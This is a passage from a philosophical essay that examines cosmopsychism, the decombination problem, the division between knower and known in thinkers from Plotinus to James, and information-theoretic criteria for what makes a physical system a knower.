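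(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩) / √2

The first arrow in each term stands for the first electron and the second arrow for the second. The pair's total spin is exactly zero, so measurements of both electrons along the same axis always give opposite results. Yet neither electron has a definite spin of its own, and each is equally likely to be measured as up or down.

Now change the minus sign to a plus:

(|↑↓⟩ + |↓↑⟩) / √2

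Each electron measured alone behaves exactly as before, with even chances along every axis, but the pair behaves differently. If the arrows stand for spin along a vertical axis, measurements along a horizontal axis always give opposite results in the first state and matching results in the second. So a complete description of each electron by itself does not determine which state the pair is in. Schaffer concludes that we should treat an entangled system as an irreducible whole. Because particles that interact generally become entangled, he thinks there is good evidence that the whole universe is one such system.

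This is a serious argument, but a pluralist could reply that entanglement is a basic relation between the two electrons, so the parts and their relations do fix the whole. The argument also depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Chalmers notes that on some interpretations the whole universe is entangled, on others nothing is, and on others regular collapses tend to destroy entanglement. The philosopher Calosi likewise argues that the case for monism varies with the interpretation. Calosi (2022) adds that treating the quantum wavefunction as a real physical thing might seem to favour monism but threatens to undermine the main quantum argument for it.

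Even if the argument succeeds, it is about which objects are fundamental and leaves open what they are like in themselves. Schaffer compares the dispute between monists and pluralists to the separate dispute between materialists and idealists about which properties are fundamental. A materialist can therefore be a priority monist. The description of the two electrons includes nothing about experience. The correlation between their spins is only information, and joining them into one system gives no reason to ascribe a feeling to it.

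Gambini (2025), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, suggests that when two things with rudimentary experience become entangled, they merge into a single subject, which would solve the combination problem. This assumes that the two things already had something like experience. It also requires robust entanglement in the brain, which Gambini accepts still needs experimental evidence. And if entanglement merges subjects and the whole universe is entangled, it is hard to see why people have not all merged into one subject.

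The argument from priority monism to cosmopsychism also needs the argument from intrinsic natures. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff supposes that the basic physical things are fields that extend throughout the universe, and that particles are local disturbances in them. He proposes that the intrinsic nature of these fields is the universe's experience. Like the argument about electrons, this proposal rests on simplicity alone.

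### The decombination problem

Anna still has her toothache, and across town Ben is listening to a cello. If their minds come from one universal mind, a cosmopsychist seems to be committed to four claims:

1. The universal mind has Anna's experience, just as she has it.
2. It also has Ben's experience, just as he has it.
3. Anna's experience excludes Ben's. To have her experience just as she has it is to have a toothache and no cello, so no single mind can have both experiences in this way.
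4. Each of their experiences is a part or aspect of the universal mind's experience.

The first three claims cannot all be true. The fourth is the reason for accepting the first two, since a mind presumably has every part of its own experience. A cosmopsychist therefore has to either deny that Anna's experience excludes Ben's, or deny that the universe has both experiences and explain in some other way how their minds depend on it.

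The philosopher Miri Albahari named this the decombination problem. Albahari (2019), in *Perennial Idealism*, lists it as the well-known problem for cosmopsychism, alongside the combination problem for panpsychism. Chalmers thinks it is just as hard as the combination problem. Wager (2020), in *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, finds the two problems almost identical, because in both cases a large mind and a smaller one within it must have different perspectives at the same time.

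The claim about exclusion is the least secure of the four. Anna does not feel the absence of a cello. If her experience is just a toothache, a larger mind could feel the toothache and hear the cello together, and its experience would include hers unchanged. But experiences that one person has together often affect one another, and a toothache during a concert may not feel quite like a toothache in silence. If this is true of experience in general, the universal mind would contain something like Anna's toothache, but not exactly what she feels.

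### A universe that has everyone's experience

In *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality* (2017), Goff treats individual minds as aspects of the universe's mind. The universe therefore has different people's experiences, so he has to deny that having one person's experience excludes having another's. Goff told Noozhawk that the consciousness of the universe is "probably just a kind of mess". Why Evolution Is True's *Philip Goff returns with panpsychism* (2018) reproduces part of an essay in which he says that a cosmopsychist need not ascribe thought or rationality to the universe.

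Albahari objects that such a universe would have contradictory thoughts. If Anna thinks that a concert ends at nine and Ben thinks that it ends at ten, the universe thinks both. Goff could reply that a messy consciousness can include the experience of having each thought without the universe believing either, since a belief also has to guide what the believer does. This reply seems reasonable, but it applies to knowledge as well. If Ben is right, the universe has his experience of thinking that the concert ends at ten but still does not know when it ends.

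Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager published what they call a blueprint for cosmopsychism in 2016. On their view, the consciousness of the cosmos is fundamental and all other consciousness derives from it, much as other objects derive from the cosmos in priority monism. They commit themselves to very little about what the cosmic mind is like, and do not require it to know anything. Their view avoids the combination problem and would still work if matter had no smallest parts, but it does not explain how one mind could derive from another. In later work Wager suggests binocular vision as a model for one perspective within another. Someone with both eyes open sees a single scene to which each eye contributes a slightly different view. This makes it easier to believe that a mind can contain more than one view, and so to reject the claim that one view must exclude others. However, the left eye's view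 does not seem to belong to a separate subject who sees nothing else, as a person's view does.

Bernardo Kastrup goes further and holds that only cosmic consciousness exists. People and other living things are its "alters", the psychiatric term for the distinct personalities of someone with dissociative identity disorder. In a normal mind, he says, a feeling evokes an idea, which brings up a memory, which leads to a thought. He draws these contents as a network of linked points, where each can be reached from any other. Dissociation cuts the links around one group of points, which becomes an alter with a private field of experience. On this account, Anna cannot read Ben's thoughts because they are separate alters of one consciousness.

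Of these universal minds, Kastrup's comes closest to being a thinker. He describes the inanimate world as the outward appearance of its thoughts. But by "thoughts" he means everything in a mind except perceptions, so the term includes feelings, and he models cosmic consciousness on the human mind because that is the best sample available. He holds that the cosmic mind had thoughts but no perceptions before the first living thing. In his account, perception began once there was a boundary that the surrounding thoughts could affect from outside, and organisms perceive a compressed, coded representation of those thoughts. He therefore explains how an organism could represent the world around it, but he has no similar explanation of how the cosmic mind could be right or wrong about anything.

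Kastrup's advantage is that dissociation really happens. He cites a 2015 medical report on a German woman who had several alters, some of whom said they were blind. While a blind alter was in control, the brain activity normally associated with sight was missing, even though her eyes were open. It returned when a sighted alter took over. This is striking evidence that dissociation can block perception. But those alters took turns, whereas Anna and Ben are conscious at the same time. Kastrup therefore also cites psychiatric case reports in which one alter seemed to remain conscious while another was in control. These are closer to what he needs, though they depend on interpreting what a patient says and does. All the alters in such cases also share a brain, whose processes can become disconnected from one another in ways that doctors can partly observe. Nobody has identified anything in the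 universe at large that plays the brain's role.

Cutting the links between experiences may not explain why people's experiences are separate. A person can feel an itch and hear a bell at the same time without either bringing the other to mind. So if cutting the links only stops one experience from evoking another, the cosmic mind could still feel the toothache and hear the cello together. If it also stops them from being experienced together, how it does so still needs explaining. Kastrup says that the separation between alters and cosmic consciousness is an illusion and that everyone's sense of being an "I" is the cosmic one. In effect, he denies that Anna's experience excludes Ben's, but he then has to explain who has the illusion of being only Anna. Chalmers raises a related worry about the view that each person is the universe, which seems to imply that everyone is the same subject and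 has the same experiences.

### A universe that does not have our experience

Itay Shani (2015) describes cosmic consciousness as an ocean and individual subjects as vortices in it. As Kastrup explains the view, the ocean is a realm of creative activity with its own capacity for experience and a basic sense of self. Each vortex gets these features from the ocean, while its particular character comes from local patterns of activity. So there is a universal subject, but these features do not include beliefs or knowledge. In *Cosmopsychism and Consciousness Research*, Keppler and Shani (2020) identify the ocean with a physical field and ascribe no concrete conscious state to it when it is undisturbed.

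Shani responds to the decombination problem by holding that the universal mind only partly grounds an individual one. Anna depends on the ocean, but her perspective is not simply a piece of the ocean's experience, so the ocean need not have her toothache just as she has it, which removes the contradiction. But then whatever makes the perspective hers does not come entirely from the universal mind and needs further explanation. Shani suggests that experience becomes more intense and focused within the boundary of a vortex. Kastrup objects that focus does not produce privacy, since a man concentrating on the words he is typing can still see the edge of his visual field. Shani also starts with particle-sized vortices and builds people out of them, so he has to explain both how the cosmic mind divides and how the resulting small minds combine.

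In Goff's more recent theory, hybrid cosmopsychism, a new subject comes into existence when a brain reaches the right condition, and it takes over certain experiences, such as the toothache, that until then belonged to the universe. The universe gets them back when the person dies. Goff compares this to a witch who passes each of her headaches to a passer-by. He gets the very same headache, not a new one just like it, and she no longer has it. So the universe does not have Anna's or Ben's experiences while they have them. Those experiences are still aspects of the fields that physicists study, but they are no longer aspects of the universe's experience.

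For this, Goff needs one kind of basic law to determine exactly when a new subject appears and another to determine which aspects of the experience in that region the subject takes over. The experience underlying all the physical detail of Anna's brain would be far too crowded to be hers, so she gets a thinned-out version that matches the brain's large-scale organisation. He compares this to dividing up a view of a lake with trees and birds, so that one subject gets the lake and another gets the trees and birds.

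The thinning is also his reason for starting from the universe. If Anna took over experiences from separate particles instead, she would have many points of feeling but would not feel the relations between the particles. He says elsewhere in the paper that six brain states that happen to form a circle do not give anyone an experience of a circle. The universe's experience already includes the relations, and a law can select from them. This is an advantage on the problem of structure, if experience can pass from one subject to another. James, who thought of each feeling as shut in its own skin, would presumably have denied that it can.

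The bigger problem is with the laws themselves. Panpsychists criticise materialists for letting experience appear inexplicably, yet Goff now holds that subjects appear because of a basic law. He replies that no new kind of property appears, so brains still obey ordinary physics, whereas dualism would lead us to expect them to behave differently. But laws about when a subject appears would probably have to be stated in terms of something as complicated as the organisation of a brain, unlike the basic laws known to physicists.

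To make the proposal concrete, Goff borrows from integrated information theory, on which a system is conscious if it has more integrated information than any of its parts or anything that it is part of. He has to change the theory first, because its usual form does not allow Anna and the universe to be conscious at the same time. Even then, protons might count as subjects and take over experience of their own. Goff replies that the universe would keep whatever lies between them. He calls the universe's experience "meaningless" and thinks that explaining ordinary consciousness gives no reason to think the universe has intelligence or agency, although in other work he defends the view that the universe acts for a purpose. Hybrid cosmopsychism also avoids Albahari's objection about contradictory thoughts, because the thoughts belong to Anna and Ben and the universe has none.

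Albahari's solution is to remove the universal subject. She draws on the Hindu tradition of Advaita Vedanta and the reports of mystics to argue that the world is grounded in a universal consciousness that is "not structured by subject or object", as quoted in Closer To Truth's *Albahari's Perennial Idealism*. Her *Is Universal Consciousness Fit for Ground?* describes this consciousness as pure and unconditioned. On her view, it does not have Anna's or Ben's experiences, because there is no cosmic subject to have them, and their experiences are not parts of a larger one.

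This avoids the contradiction completely but makes Anna's origin harder to explain, because Albahari has to derive many subjects from none, while other cosmopsychists start with one. Wager argues that explaining how individual perspectives emerge from such a ground is at least as difficult as the problem Albahari set out to avoid. Goff writes that he is "fascinated, but ultimately unconvinced" by her argument. It is also unclear what consciousness without a subject would be, since Strawson and others hold that experience requires an experiencer. Albahari can reply that this is true only of ordinary consciousness. Even so, a consciousness with no subject and no object has no knower and nothing to be known.

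## The division between knower and known as the basis of mind

Albahari's idea of consciousness without subject or object conflicts with a view many philosophers hold, that mind begins when a knower becomes separate from what it knows. In *Does 'Consciousness' Exist?*, James (1904) describes followers of Kant who took this view furthest, and for whom "object-plus-subject is the minimum that can actually be".

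For the universe, the rule leads to this argument:

1. Knowing is a relation between a knower and something known.
2. Nothing exists outside the universe.
3. So if the universe knows anything, it knows itself or some part of itself.
4. It must then either divide into something that knows and something known, or have a kind of awareness that needs no division.

The first three steps are hard to fault. The fourth leaves open whether one undivided thing could know itself. Some relations can hold between a thing and itself, such as voting for someone, while others cannot, such as being taller than someone. Everyday self-knowledge gives no clear answer. When Anna knows that she is wearing odd socks, her eyes have gathered information about her feet, so this knowledge involves two parts of her. When she knows that she is thinking about socks, it is much harder to say what the two parts would be.

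### A universe in two parts

Plotinus, who taught in Rome in the third century CE, saw a problem with the idea that a self knows itself by dividing into knower and known. In *The Knowing Hypostases and the Transcendent*, a treatise from his *Enneads*, he supposes that a self splits into a part that sees and a part that is seen. The seeing part then knows the other part but not itself, so it is "merely something that knows something else". Adding a third part to watch the seeing part would not help, because the third part would not know itself either. Plotinus concludes that in real self-knowledge the knower and the known must be the same. He attributes such self-knowledge to Intellect, a divine mind that knows its own activity rather than images of things outside it.

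Yet Plotinus argues that even Intellect is in a way two. To think, a mind must distinguish one thing from another, so it could say nothing about a perfectly uniform unity. Even the thought "I am this particular thing" is false if the thing is distinct from the thinker, and if the thinker includes the thing, the thinker has more than one element. He therefore places above Intellect the One, the absolutely simple source of everything, which "neither knows itself nor is known in itself". He denies that this is a defect, because only something that needs itself has to know itself, and the One needs nothing.

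Unlike the One, the physical universe has an enormous number of parts, so it meets the requirement of plurality without having to divide itself. The requirement that the knower also know itself as knower is harder to meet. An astronomer who measures the distance to a galaxy leaves herself out of the measurement. Even a psychologist who studies the astronomer leaves himself out of the study.

George Spencer Brown, in *Laws of Form* (1969), reached a similar conclusion from physics. The book builds a system of logic from the act of drawing a distinction, as a circle on a page separates inside from outside. In the notes at the end, Spencer Brown observes that a physicist is made of the particles he describes, so in him the world sees itself. To do this, the world has to divide into a part that sees and a part that is seen. Whatever it sees is then only partly itself, and the world "will always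 partially elude itself".

Spencer Brown also says that the world is constructed "in order" to see itself. The existence of physicists shows that the world can produce things that see, but not that it was constructed for that purpose, just as a cliff can be climbed without anyone having made it for climbing. Spencer Brown admits it is hard to explain why a world should want to see itself, and suggests there may be nothing to explain.

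His claim that the world always eludes itself does not follow from the division between knower and known, because the division does not show that some fact must escape everyone. An observer may be missing from her own view at a given moment, but a colleague can observe her, and she can observe the colleague. It is a separate mathematical question whether one part of the world could hold a complete picture of the whole, including that picture. Royce illustrated this question with a map that has to contain itself.

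Johann Gottlieb Fichte (1762–1814) held that there could be no self without a division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Gottlieb Fichte* (2001) explains that his system begins with the proposition "the I posits itself", where "posit" means "be aware of". But an unlimited self could never become aware of itself. The self has to discover a check on its activity, which it takes first as a feeling, then as a sensation, then as the perception of a thing and finally as a concept. To explain the check to itself, the self posits a "Not-I", a world of objects. Similarly, someone who walks into a table in the dark learns from the bump both that there is a table and where her own body stops.

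Fichte concluded that the "absolute I" is an abstraction and that only finite, embodied individuals can exist as selves, though many readers took him to be describing a cosmic mind that splits off a world in order to find itself. If he is right that a self needs a limit, that counts against treating the universe as a single self. The check is a self's encounter with its own finitude, and it is hard to see what could check something that includes everything. Parts of the universe do resist one another, as Anna's left hand can resist her right, but Anna feels the resistance because both hands send signals to one brain.

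The psychologist Max Velmans (2008), in *Reflexive monism*, offers a modern version in which the knowers are clearly parts of the universe. Velmans thinks everything consists of one basic stuff that can appear both physically and as conscious experience. The universe began in an undifferentiated state and separated into distinct physical things, some of which, such as human beings, can have experience. Each person has a view of themselves and of the rest of the universe, and in this way the universe "becomes conscious in manifold ways of itself".

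Velmans's theory of perception moves the division between knower and known. When a woman looks at a cat, a dualist puts her experience of the cat in an immaterial mind, and a reductionist puts it in her brain. Velmans replies that she finds only one cat, out in the room, and none in her head. The cat as she sees it is her experience, and it differs from the cat itself, which reflects light into her eyes. So Velmans gives up the division between her experience and the world as it appears to her, but keeps the one between her and the animal.

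Velmans's view of the universe is close to what Sagan probably meant, with a theory of matter added. Velmans writes that "at least some" physical things have the potential for experience, which he says is consistent with panpsychism but does not imply it. In his account, separation into parts gives each creature its own perspective, but he does not say that it makes the creature conscious.

### Awareness without a division

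If one part of the universe knows another, only the first part is the knower. Anyone who claims that the whole universe is the knower must explain how a thing can be aware of itself without being divided into knower and known.

Aristotle gives the classic model in the *Metaphysics*, where he asks what a divine mind would think about. If it thought about nothing, it would be no better than someone asleep. If it thought about something else, its value would depend on that thing, which would then be more precious than the thinking. He concludes that it must think about itself, and that "its thinking is a thinking on thinking".

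Aristotle at once objects that knowledge and perception always seem to be about something else, "and themselves only by the way". A man looking at a tree is aware of the tree, and only in passing of his looking. He answers that where no matter is involved, a thought and its object need not differ. When a geometer thinks through the definition of a triangle, the definition is both what she is thinking about and what her thought contains, so she does not have to match her thought to a wooden triangle.

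This does not apply to a physical universe, because it has matter. It is doubtful even for the geometer. Ben can think through the same definition tomorrow, so the definition seems distinct from her act of thinking it. Aristotle himself mentions this difference between thinking and its object, but holds that it disappears in a mind without matter. Plotinus accepted that Intellect is identical with its objects but still thought that any thinking involves two elements, so he put the One above Intellect.

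A better argument for undivided awareness comes from ordinary people. The physicist Ernst Mach, tired after a night on a train, once climbed into an omnibus and thought how shabby the man getting in at the other end looked. He was looking at himself in a mirror. Mach knew a good deal about the man, but did not know that the man was himself. He could have found out by raising an arm and watching the man do the same, but this test works only for someone who already knows that he is raising his own arm.

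Philosophers call the difficulty the reflection regress:

1. Suppose that a person knows herself only by reflection, which means making herself the object of a further thought.
2. To know that this object is herself, she must recognise it by some feature.
3. She can do so only if she already knows that she has that feature.
4. By the first step, she knows this only through an earlier reflection, which needs a still earlier one, and so on.

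Self-knowledge could then never begin, so the argument's first step must be false. The philosopher Dieter Henrich credited Fichte with discovering this problem. Fichte's solution was that the self is immediately present to itself before subject and object are separated, and he called this presence "intellectual intuition". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he inferred it as something that ordinary consciousness presupposes. He did not claim to have observed it. Hegel's *The Difference Between Fichte's and Schelling's System of Philosophy* similarly describes self-consciousness as an act unlike all others because its object is the same as its subject.

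The regress does refute the idea that all self-knowledge comes from recognising oneself, but there is a less mysterious way to stop it. Anna does not notice a toothache and then check whose it is. This could be because her awareness is present to itself, or because she has nerves only in her own teeth, so any toothache she feels in this way is hers. Similarly, the word "I" refers to whoever thinks or says it, so she doesn't have to pick herself out from other people before using it.

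A universe would be even less able to misidentify itself, since there is nothing else that it could mistake for itself. A stone never mistakes anything for itself either, so this inability contributes to self-knowledge only if the universe can think about itself.

The Buddhist philosopher Dignaga, who lived in India around 500 CE, held that every cognition is aware of itself. When Ben sees a blue cloth, Dignaga would regard the appearance of blue and Ben's awareness of seeing it as aspects of one event. He based his argument on memory. The next day, Ben remembers both the cloth and seeing it. People can remember only what they have experienced, so Ben must have experienced his seeing at the time. If this had required a second cognition, he could remember that one too, which would have required a third, and so on without end. His mind could then never have moved on to anything other than the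 cloth and his awareness of it.

Philosophers of the rival Nyaya school replied that a second cognition makes a person aware of the first, but that not every cognition needs one. Ben can see the cloth without noticing that he sees it, and the series ends when his attention turns elsewhere. The eighth-century Buddhist writer Shantideva questioned the premise about memory. A man bitten by a poisonous rat feels the bite but not the poison. When he later falls ill, he remembers the bite and realises that the poison entered then. In the same way, Ben may remember the cloth and realise that he must have seen it.

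These are good replies, although remembering a sight usually feels more direct than inferring that one saw it. Even if Dignaga was right, his argument shows only that a brief mental event is aware of itself. As a Buddhist, he denied that a lasting self lies behind such events, and his argument gives no reason to think they all belong to one mind.

Advaita Vedanta, the Hindu tradition on which Albahari draws, aims at a single universal awareness. In one of its main scriptures, the *Brihadaranyaka Upanishad*, the sage Yajnavalkya tells his wife that one person sees another only where there is a kind of duality. Where everything has become one's own self, he asks, whom could one see, and by what means? Shankara, who gave the tradition its classical form in about the eighth century, and his followers held that awareness is self-luminous, like a lamp that lights up a room and needs no second lamp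 to be seen. In their view, awareness reveals objects without ever becoming an object, so nobody has to find it and then recognise it as her own.

Unlike Dignaga, Advaitins take this awareness to be permanent and the same in everyone. They argue that only the objects of awareness differ, so without the toothache and the cello, nothing would distinguish Anna's awareness from Ben's. But the two could be exactly alike and still be two, as blank sheets of paper can. Ramanuja, a later Vedantin who opposed Shankara's view, argued that awareness is always someone's awareness of something, so none would remain if both the person and the object were gone. Advaitins point to dreamless sleep, because a woman who wakes up and says "I slept well and knew nothing" seems to be reporting a time when she was aware of no object. She could instead be inferring it from the clock and from how rested she feels.

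Advaitins largely accept that the underlying awareness does not know anything in the ordinary sense. They hold that the difference between knower and known belongs to the world of apparent duality, and that this awareness is not another knower within that world.

### Knower and known as two roles

James thought that both sides were looking for something that does not exist. The neo-Kantians he criticised treated experience as having two ingredients, consciousness and its content, like a paint made of oil and pigment. James replied that in a pot in a shop, all of the paint is goods for sale, while on a canvas, with other paints around it, all of it represents part of a scene. Its function changes because its surroundings change, not because it has separated into two ingredients.

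A room in which someone sits reading also has two functions. James explains how it can be both in the house and in the reader's mind by comparing it to a point where two lines cross. One line is the history of the house, with its carpentry and wallpaper, and the other is the reader's biography. The same experience is the thing known in the history of the house and a state of mind in the biography. As part of the house, the room may have stood for thirty years, and destroying it would take an earthquake or a gang of men. As part of the biography, it may have begun a moment ago, and it ends when the reader shuts his eyes.

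On this account, experience is not inherently divided into knower and known, so there is no division for a cosmic mind to have made. The two roles come "by way of addition", when a later experience has an earlier one as its object and relates it to these two contexts. This also makes the regress harmless, because the later experience can become the object of another but need not. An experience can occur and guide what a person does without anyone looking back at it.

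James does not apply the account to the universe as a whole, but it would be a problem for the view that the whole knows itself. On his account, a piece of experience becomes a knower or a thing known through its relations to what surrounds it. The universe has no surroundings, so it could not acquire either role. An astronomer's thoughts about the universe can take the role of knower because they are surrounded by the rest of her life.

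The theory has trouble explaining mistakes. If what represents and what it represents are "numerically the same", it is hard to see how Mach could have been wrong about the man on the omnibus. James can say that later experiences correct earlier ones. He notes that people learn to tell real things from imagined ones by differences in what they do, since real fires always burn sticks and imagined ones need not. He explains knowledge of things out of sight differently: a thought knows a thing by leading, through a series of experiences, to a perception of it. A mistaken thought would lead somewhere else. This account handles error better, but it makes the knower and the known two experiences again, divided as the terms of an ordinary relation.

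Some readers will object that James has left consciousness out, since they can feel their own thinking as it flows. James replies that when he examines this stream in himself, he finds that it is chiefly his breathing, along with some muscular adjustments in the head. That may be an accurate report of what he noticed, but a swimmer holding her breath is still aware of the water.

James begins by supposing that everything consists of "pure experience", which can make his theory look like panpsychism. Later in the paper he withdraws the idea of a single stuff and says there are as many stuffs as there are qualities in the things people experience. In either case, pure experience might be everywhere without knowledge being everywhere, because a piece of it on its own is only potentially a subject or an object and does not know anything.

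### Whether every division makes a mind

Even if the neo-Kantians were right that every mind involves a division between knower and known, it would not follow that there is a mind wherever there is such a division. Every ordinary fire needs oxygen, but a sealed bottle of oxygen is not on fire. When a camera photographs a street, one thing makes a record of another, and the picture contains plenty of information about the street, but hardly anyone would say that the camera knows what the street looks like.

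One could object that the camera and the street are not divided in the relevant way, because the camera is not a knower. This saves the claim but makes it trivial, since it then means only that there is a mind wherever something knows. To explain where minds come from, the claim has to describe the division without mentioning knowers. One could describe it, for instance, as a relation in which one thing's states depend on another's, but the camera and the street fit that description.

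*Laws of Form* makes the step from division to mind look easier than it is. Its last chapter argues that an observer distinguishes the space he occupies and is therefore also a mark, like a circle on a page, so that the first distinction, the mark and the observer are identical "in the form". Robertson, a sympathetic commentator, credits the book with showing how merely making a distinction creates space, and how time emerges as well. But the formal system is very general. *A Note on Spencer-Brown's Algebra* (Ellerman, 2018) recounts how later writers showed that it is the two-element Boolean algebra, which engineers use for circuits. Spencer Brown himself says that it applies to doors that are open or shut. If an observer and a door can have the same form, the form leaves out whatever makes one of them an observer.

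Spencer Brown supports the same point with another example, an expression written on the Earth in enormous brackets, one along the Equator and others around the coasts of Australia and New Zealand's South Island. The expression reads differently from London, Cape Town, Melbourne and Christchurch, because nothing on a globe determines which bracket is outermost. He concludes that anyone who writes such an expression must also indicate where the observer stands. Even a complete division of the surface does not supply an observer.

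Plotinus wrote that a mind that does not distinguish one item from another has only a kind of contact that comes before knowledge, "without affirmation or comprehension". In his account, the senses take in the sight of a man and pass it to the understanding, which uses memory to identify him as Socrates and may also judge him good by a standard of its own. A camera only takes in the sight of the street, which explains why it does not know the street. But this explanation relies on memory and judgement, which a physical boundary between two things does not provide.

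A panpsychist could instead accept that the camera has some experience, at least in its particles. But the particles would have that experience whether or not the lens cap was on, so it would not depend on the division between camera and street. It also would not give the camera any knowledge. Advaitins also deny that division produces awareness. They hold that even a human mind is unconscious in itself, and that awareness lights it up as a lamp lights up a room.

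A follower of Fichte could say that the division has to exist for the thing itself. The photographer distinguishes the camera from the street, but the camera does not distinguish itself from anything, even when it photographs itself in a mirror. This is the most promising reply, because it requires something that people have and cameras lack. But a healthy immune system treats the body's own cells differently from foreign ones without any sign of being aware of either. The defender can answer that the immune system does not draw the distinction consciously. But then the right kind of division already depends on consciousness, so it cannot explain consciousness.

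## What makes a physical system a knower

If dividing one thing from another does not make either a knower, something more is needed. Philosophers and physicists have proposed several conditions, and a rock on the moon is a good test of them. Suppose the rock is always hot in sunlight and always cold in shade. A scientist on Earth who received its temperature by radio could work out whether the rock was in sunlight, but hardly anyone would say that the rock knew.

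The rock certainly carries information about the sunlight. The usual measure of how much is called mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here X is the rock's temperature, Y is the sunlight, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. If they had nothing to do with each other, the probability of each combination would be p(x) times p(y), every logarithm would be zero, and so would the total. Now suppose that light and dark are equally likely. Only two combinations ever occur, hot with light and cold with dark, and each has a probability of ½. The separate probabilities are also ½, so their product is ¼, and

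I = ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the temperature matched the sunlight only nine times out of ten, with errors equally likely both ways, the rock would carry about 0.53 bits. The formula is symmetric in X and Y, so when the match is perfect, the sunlight also carries one bit about the rock.

### Answering questions

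In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in every possibility consistent with its own state. If a rock is hot only when the sun is shining on it, then whenever it is hot, it "knows" that it is in sunlight. The rock also meets Halpern and Moses's two requirements, since what it "knows" is true and depends only on its own state. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls this result a pathology.

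In the same logic, agents know every consequence of what they know. If Ben multiplies two huge primes and tells Anna the product, she automatically counts as knowing the two primes, because no other primes have that product.

Wolpert argues that the logic leaves out every knower's ability to answer questions correctly about what it knows. He models a knower as a device with a setting, which fixes the question it is considering, and an output, which is yes or no. Suppose Bob knows the colour of the sky over Greenwich. For each colour, there must be a setting in which he considers whether the sky is that colour, and his output must then be right in every history of the universe under consideration. It is not enough for him to be right only when the sky is blue, because he can't tell beforehand whether it is. When it is blue, he must also say yes to blue and no to the other colours. Without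 this condition, a device that could only rule out colours might count as knowing the sky's colour.

The rock has nothing that looks like a setting for questions. Anna doesn't necessarily know the two primes, since she may be unable to answer questions about them.

A stored record is not enough either. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) describes a scientist watching an encrypted video of a tree falling in a forest. If she cannot decode it, she does not observe the fall by watching the video, even though the scrambled picture still depends on what the tree did. Although Wolpert says that knowledge belongs to sentient agents, his definition does not include experience, and one of his earlier examples of an observing device consists only of hardware. He also uses such devices to prove limits on what any knower inside a universe can know about it.

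### Reliable signals and what they are for

The philosopher Fred Dretske set a stricter standard for information itself in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the information that something is so, he argued, only if the probability that it is so, given the signal, is 1. He required certainty so that information would not be lost as it was passed on. If ten people pass on a message and each has a 95% chance of getting it right, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%, so any lower standard could fail over a long enough chain.

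By this standard, a wet pavement does not carry the information that it has rained if a street cleaner might have hosed it down. Critics objected that hardly anything would then carry information, since almost any signal could mislead. Dretske replied that only relevant possibilities count, so the wet pavement might still carry that information in a town without street cleaners. This is sensible, but it leaves open who or what determines which possibilities are relevant.

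The moon rock passes even this test, because its temperature never misleads. Dretske excluded such things by requiring a knower to have a belief caused by the information. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he explained how a physical state could become a belief. Suppose a bird eats a striped caterpillar and gets sick. From then on, the brain state that normally occurs when it sees stripes stops it from pecking, because stripes went with a caterpillar that made it ill. The state now has a function, and the bird makes a mistake if it avoids a striped caterpillar that is harmless. The rock's temperature has no such function, so the rock cannot be mistaken about the sun.

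This account makes belief depend on the past. If an identical bird formed by chance this morning, it would avoid striped caterpillars too, but its brain states would not yet represent anything. Some philosophers accept this result, while others prefer a test based only on how a thing works now.

### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose such a test. They call information semantic, or meaningful, if a system needs it to keep itself in existence. To find out whether a system has any, they do the following:

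1. Divide the world into the system and its environment.
2. Work out how well the system has held together after some chosen time.
3. Do this again from a scrambled start, in which each state of the system is as likely as before but no longer matches the state of its environment.
4. Compare the two results.

They imagine birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where. Moving the birds to random places would make them more likely to starve within a year, whereas swapping rocks between fields would not make the rocks crumble any sooner. A hurricane draws energy from a warm sea and keeps itself going, but it would probably last the next hour just as well if someone moved it to another stretch of warm sea under cool air. It needs energy from its surroundings but hardly any information about them. The moon rock would fail the test for the same reason as the rocks in the fields.

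The test also measures how much of a system's information matters. In one of their models, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which. Since the places are equally likely, the agent has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. But it can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it loses nothing by confusing them. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, with probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. That comes to about 1.37 bits, and the rest of its information is true but useless to it.

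*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the test to a simulated forager by interfering with the information it got from its sensor about food. Losing information made no difference to the forager's survival until the amount left fell below a threshold, after which every further bit lost affected it. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, report similar thresholds in Daisyworld, a model of a planet whose living things help to regulate its temperature. So being very large does not disqualify a system as a knower.

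However, passing the test is not the same as knowing. An astronomer's measurement of the distance to a galaxy probably does nothing to keep her alive, yet she knows the distance. A bacterium that senses food and swims towards it passes the test, although few people would say that it knows where the food is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider a mutant that senses food and swims away. It would be more likely to survive if its information were scrambled, but the information still counts as semantic because it affects the mutant's survival.

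The result also depends on choices made by whoever applies the test. If the test covered an hour instead of a year, the birds would not starve, and their memories would make almost no difference to their survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist also chooses how to measure survival, although they think an objective measure may be possible. They use low entropy, which means that the system stays within a small range of its possible states.

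The universe as a whole fails the test at its first step, because it has no environment, and the mutual information between a system and nothing is zero. A universe might hold together for billions of years, but it could not do so by using information about its surroundings.

### Records and the epistemic cut

After the sun sets on the moon rock, the rock cools, and within a few days its surface no longer shows how hot it was. A scientist's note that the rock was hot at noon stays the same after the rock has cooled. The biologist Howard Pattee thinks that knowledge begins with this difference. He uses the term "epistemic cut" for the separation between a record and the event it records.

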